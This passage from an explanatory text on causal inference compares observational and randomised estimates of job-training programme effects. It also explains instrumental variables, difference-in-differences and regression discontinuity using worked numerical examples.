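Including sampling error, the observational estimate had a typical total error of $2,073 for a programme site of average size, compared with $2,126 for the randomised trials. The observational estimates were slightly biased, but they could use data on far more people than the trials, which were unbiased but small.

This accuracy is enough to tell very effective programmes from weak ones, but not to detect small effects. The 95% margin based on the total error is about ±$4,060. The Los Angeles estimate was within $100 of the experimental one, but with that margin nobody could have ruled out an effect of zero.

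Chetty and colleagues also investigated why they succeeded where LaLonde had failed. They repeated the analysis with controls like LaLonde's, a linear model and a sample about the size of a national survey, then varied these in different combinations. The large sample in the table is also better matched, because it includes only people who are similar in age to the participants and live in the same counties.

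| Controls | Model | Comparison sample | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like LaLonde's | Linear | Small | $4,485 |
| Like LaLonde's | Linear | Large, better matched | $3,746 |
| Like LaLonde's | Double machine learning | Small | $3,397 |
| Like LaLonde's | Double machine learning | Large, better matched | $3,279 |
| Full | Linear | Small | $3,365 |
| Full | Linear | Large, better matched | $2,698 |
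| Full | Double machine learning | Large, better matched | $1,717 |

Missing variables, poor overlap and an inflexible model all contributed to the original failure. Better controls helped most when the model was flexible and the sample was large. Work history was the most useful group of controls. Used alone, it left a typical bias of $3,822, compared with $10,603 for demographic variables alone. The model of who enrolled added little, since the outcome model by itself had a typical bias of $1,900. The sample was so large that the outcome model needed little correction for regularisation.

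One missing variable, job loss, did bias the results. Adults often enrol in training after losing a job, and the controls could not predict the loss, so the model overestimated what participants would have earned without training in the year they enrolled. Two years later, the untreated participants had mostly recovered, so the job loss had little effect on earnings and the bias largely disappeared.

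Chetty and colleagues attribute the contrast with the Facebook results to the available data. Past earnings are closely related both to who enters training and to what they earn later, whereas the Facebook researchers lacked the bidding data that determined who saw an ad. Chetty and colleagues expect their error estimate to apply only to similar programmes for working-age adults with a work history.

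An experimental result can be a poor guide to another place or year. In the Year Up United trial, the true effects at nine sites had a standard deviation of about $7,000. For a site one standard deviation above the average, using the trial's average result would give a typical error of $7,050, compared with $2,073 for an observational estimate from that site. This comparison assumes that observational bias at new sites resembles that in the 37 trials.

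### Other recent comparisons

Results from smaller data sets have been less encouraging. In *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?*, Bernard, Bryan and colleagues (2024) used 44 trials in developing countries to estimate the typical bias of observational studies, then widened those studies' confidence intervals to allow for it. With this adjustment, even an observational study with unlimited data could reliably detect only effects larger than 0.3 standard deviations, and many worthwhile programmes have smaller effects. Chetty and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results partly to the trials' small samples.

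Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, studied a software feature that a company released at random to one group of users and made optional for a similar group. They could recover the experimental effect from the users who chose for themselves, "but only with careful modeling choices". Because some analyses of the same data succeeded, the failure of others was at least partly due to the estimator.

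### When a full experiment is not possible

Researchers can sometimes avoid assuming unconfoundedness by using another source of variation in the treatment. Each of the three common designs requires a different assumption.

An instrumental variable, such as the scholarship lottery described earlier, must be linked to the outcome only through the treatment. In the linear model Y = βX + γU + e, an instrument Z that is unrelated to both U and e gives

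Cov(Z, Y) = β Cov(Z, X), so β = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, X).

Using a lottery as an instrument removes the bias from the omitted variable U, even though U is unmeasured. Suppose lottery winners are 20 percentage points more likely than losers to get a degree and earn 0.40 more per hour on average. The estimated effect of a degree is then 0.40/0.20 = 2.0 per hour. If winning also raised wages by 0.10 in some other way, such as by reducing debt, the true effect would be (0.40 − 0.10)/0.20 = 1.5. A weaker link between the instrument and the treatment magnifies this kind of error. If effects vary between people, the estimate usually applies only to those whose treatment the instrument changed.

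Not everyone in the test group saw the ad, so Gordon and colleagues used random assignment as an instrument to calculate the experimental lifts. If being in the test group raised purchases by 0.077 points and 77% of the group saw the ad, the effect on those who saw it was 0.077/0.77 = 0.1 points. This assumes that assignment affected purchases only through seeing the ad.

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated group. It removes any confounder whose effect on the outcome stays constant. Instead of unconfoundedness, it assumes parallel trends: without the treatment, both groups would have changed by the same amount. This assumption often fails for job training. Suppose participants normally earn $14,000, drop to $9,000 after losing a job, enrol in a useless programme and then return to $14,000. If other people's earnings stay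 level, the estimated effect of the programme will be $5,000. Comparing the two groups' earnings over several earlier years would reveal the drop.

Regression discontinuity applies when a rule assigns the treatment at a cutoff. If a company gives a discount to every customer whose usage score is below 50, an analyst can compare customers just below 50 with those just above it. The analyst must assume that, without the discount, the renewal rate would change smoothly around the cutoff. This assumption fails if customers below 50 also get a sales call, or if staff adjust scores to help favoured customers qualify. The comparison estimates the discount's effect on renewal only for customers near the cutoff, who may respond differently from the company's heaviest users.
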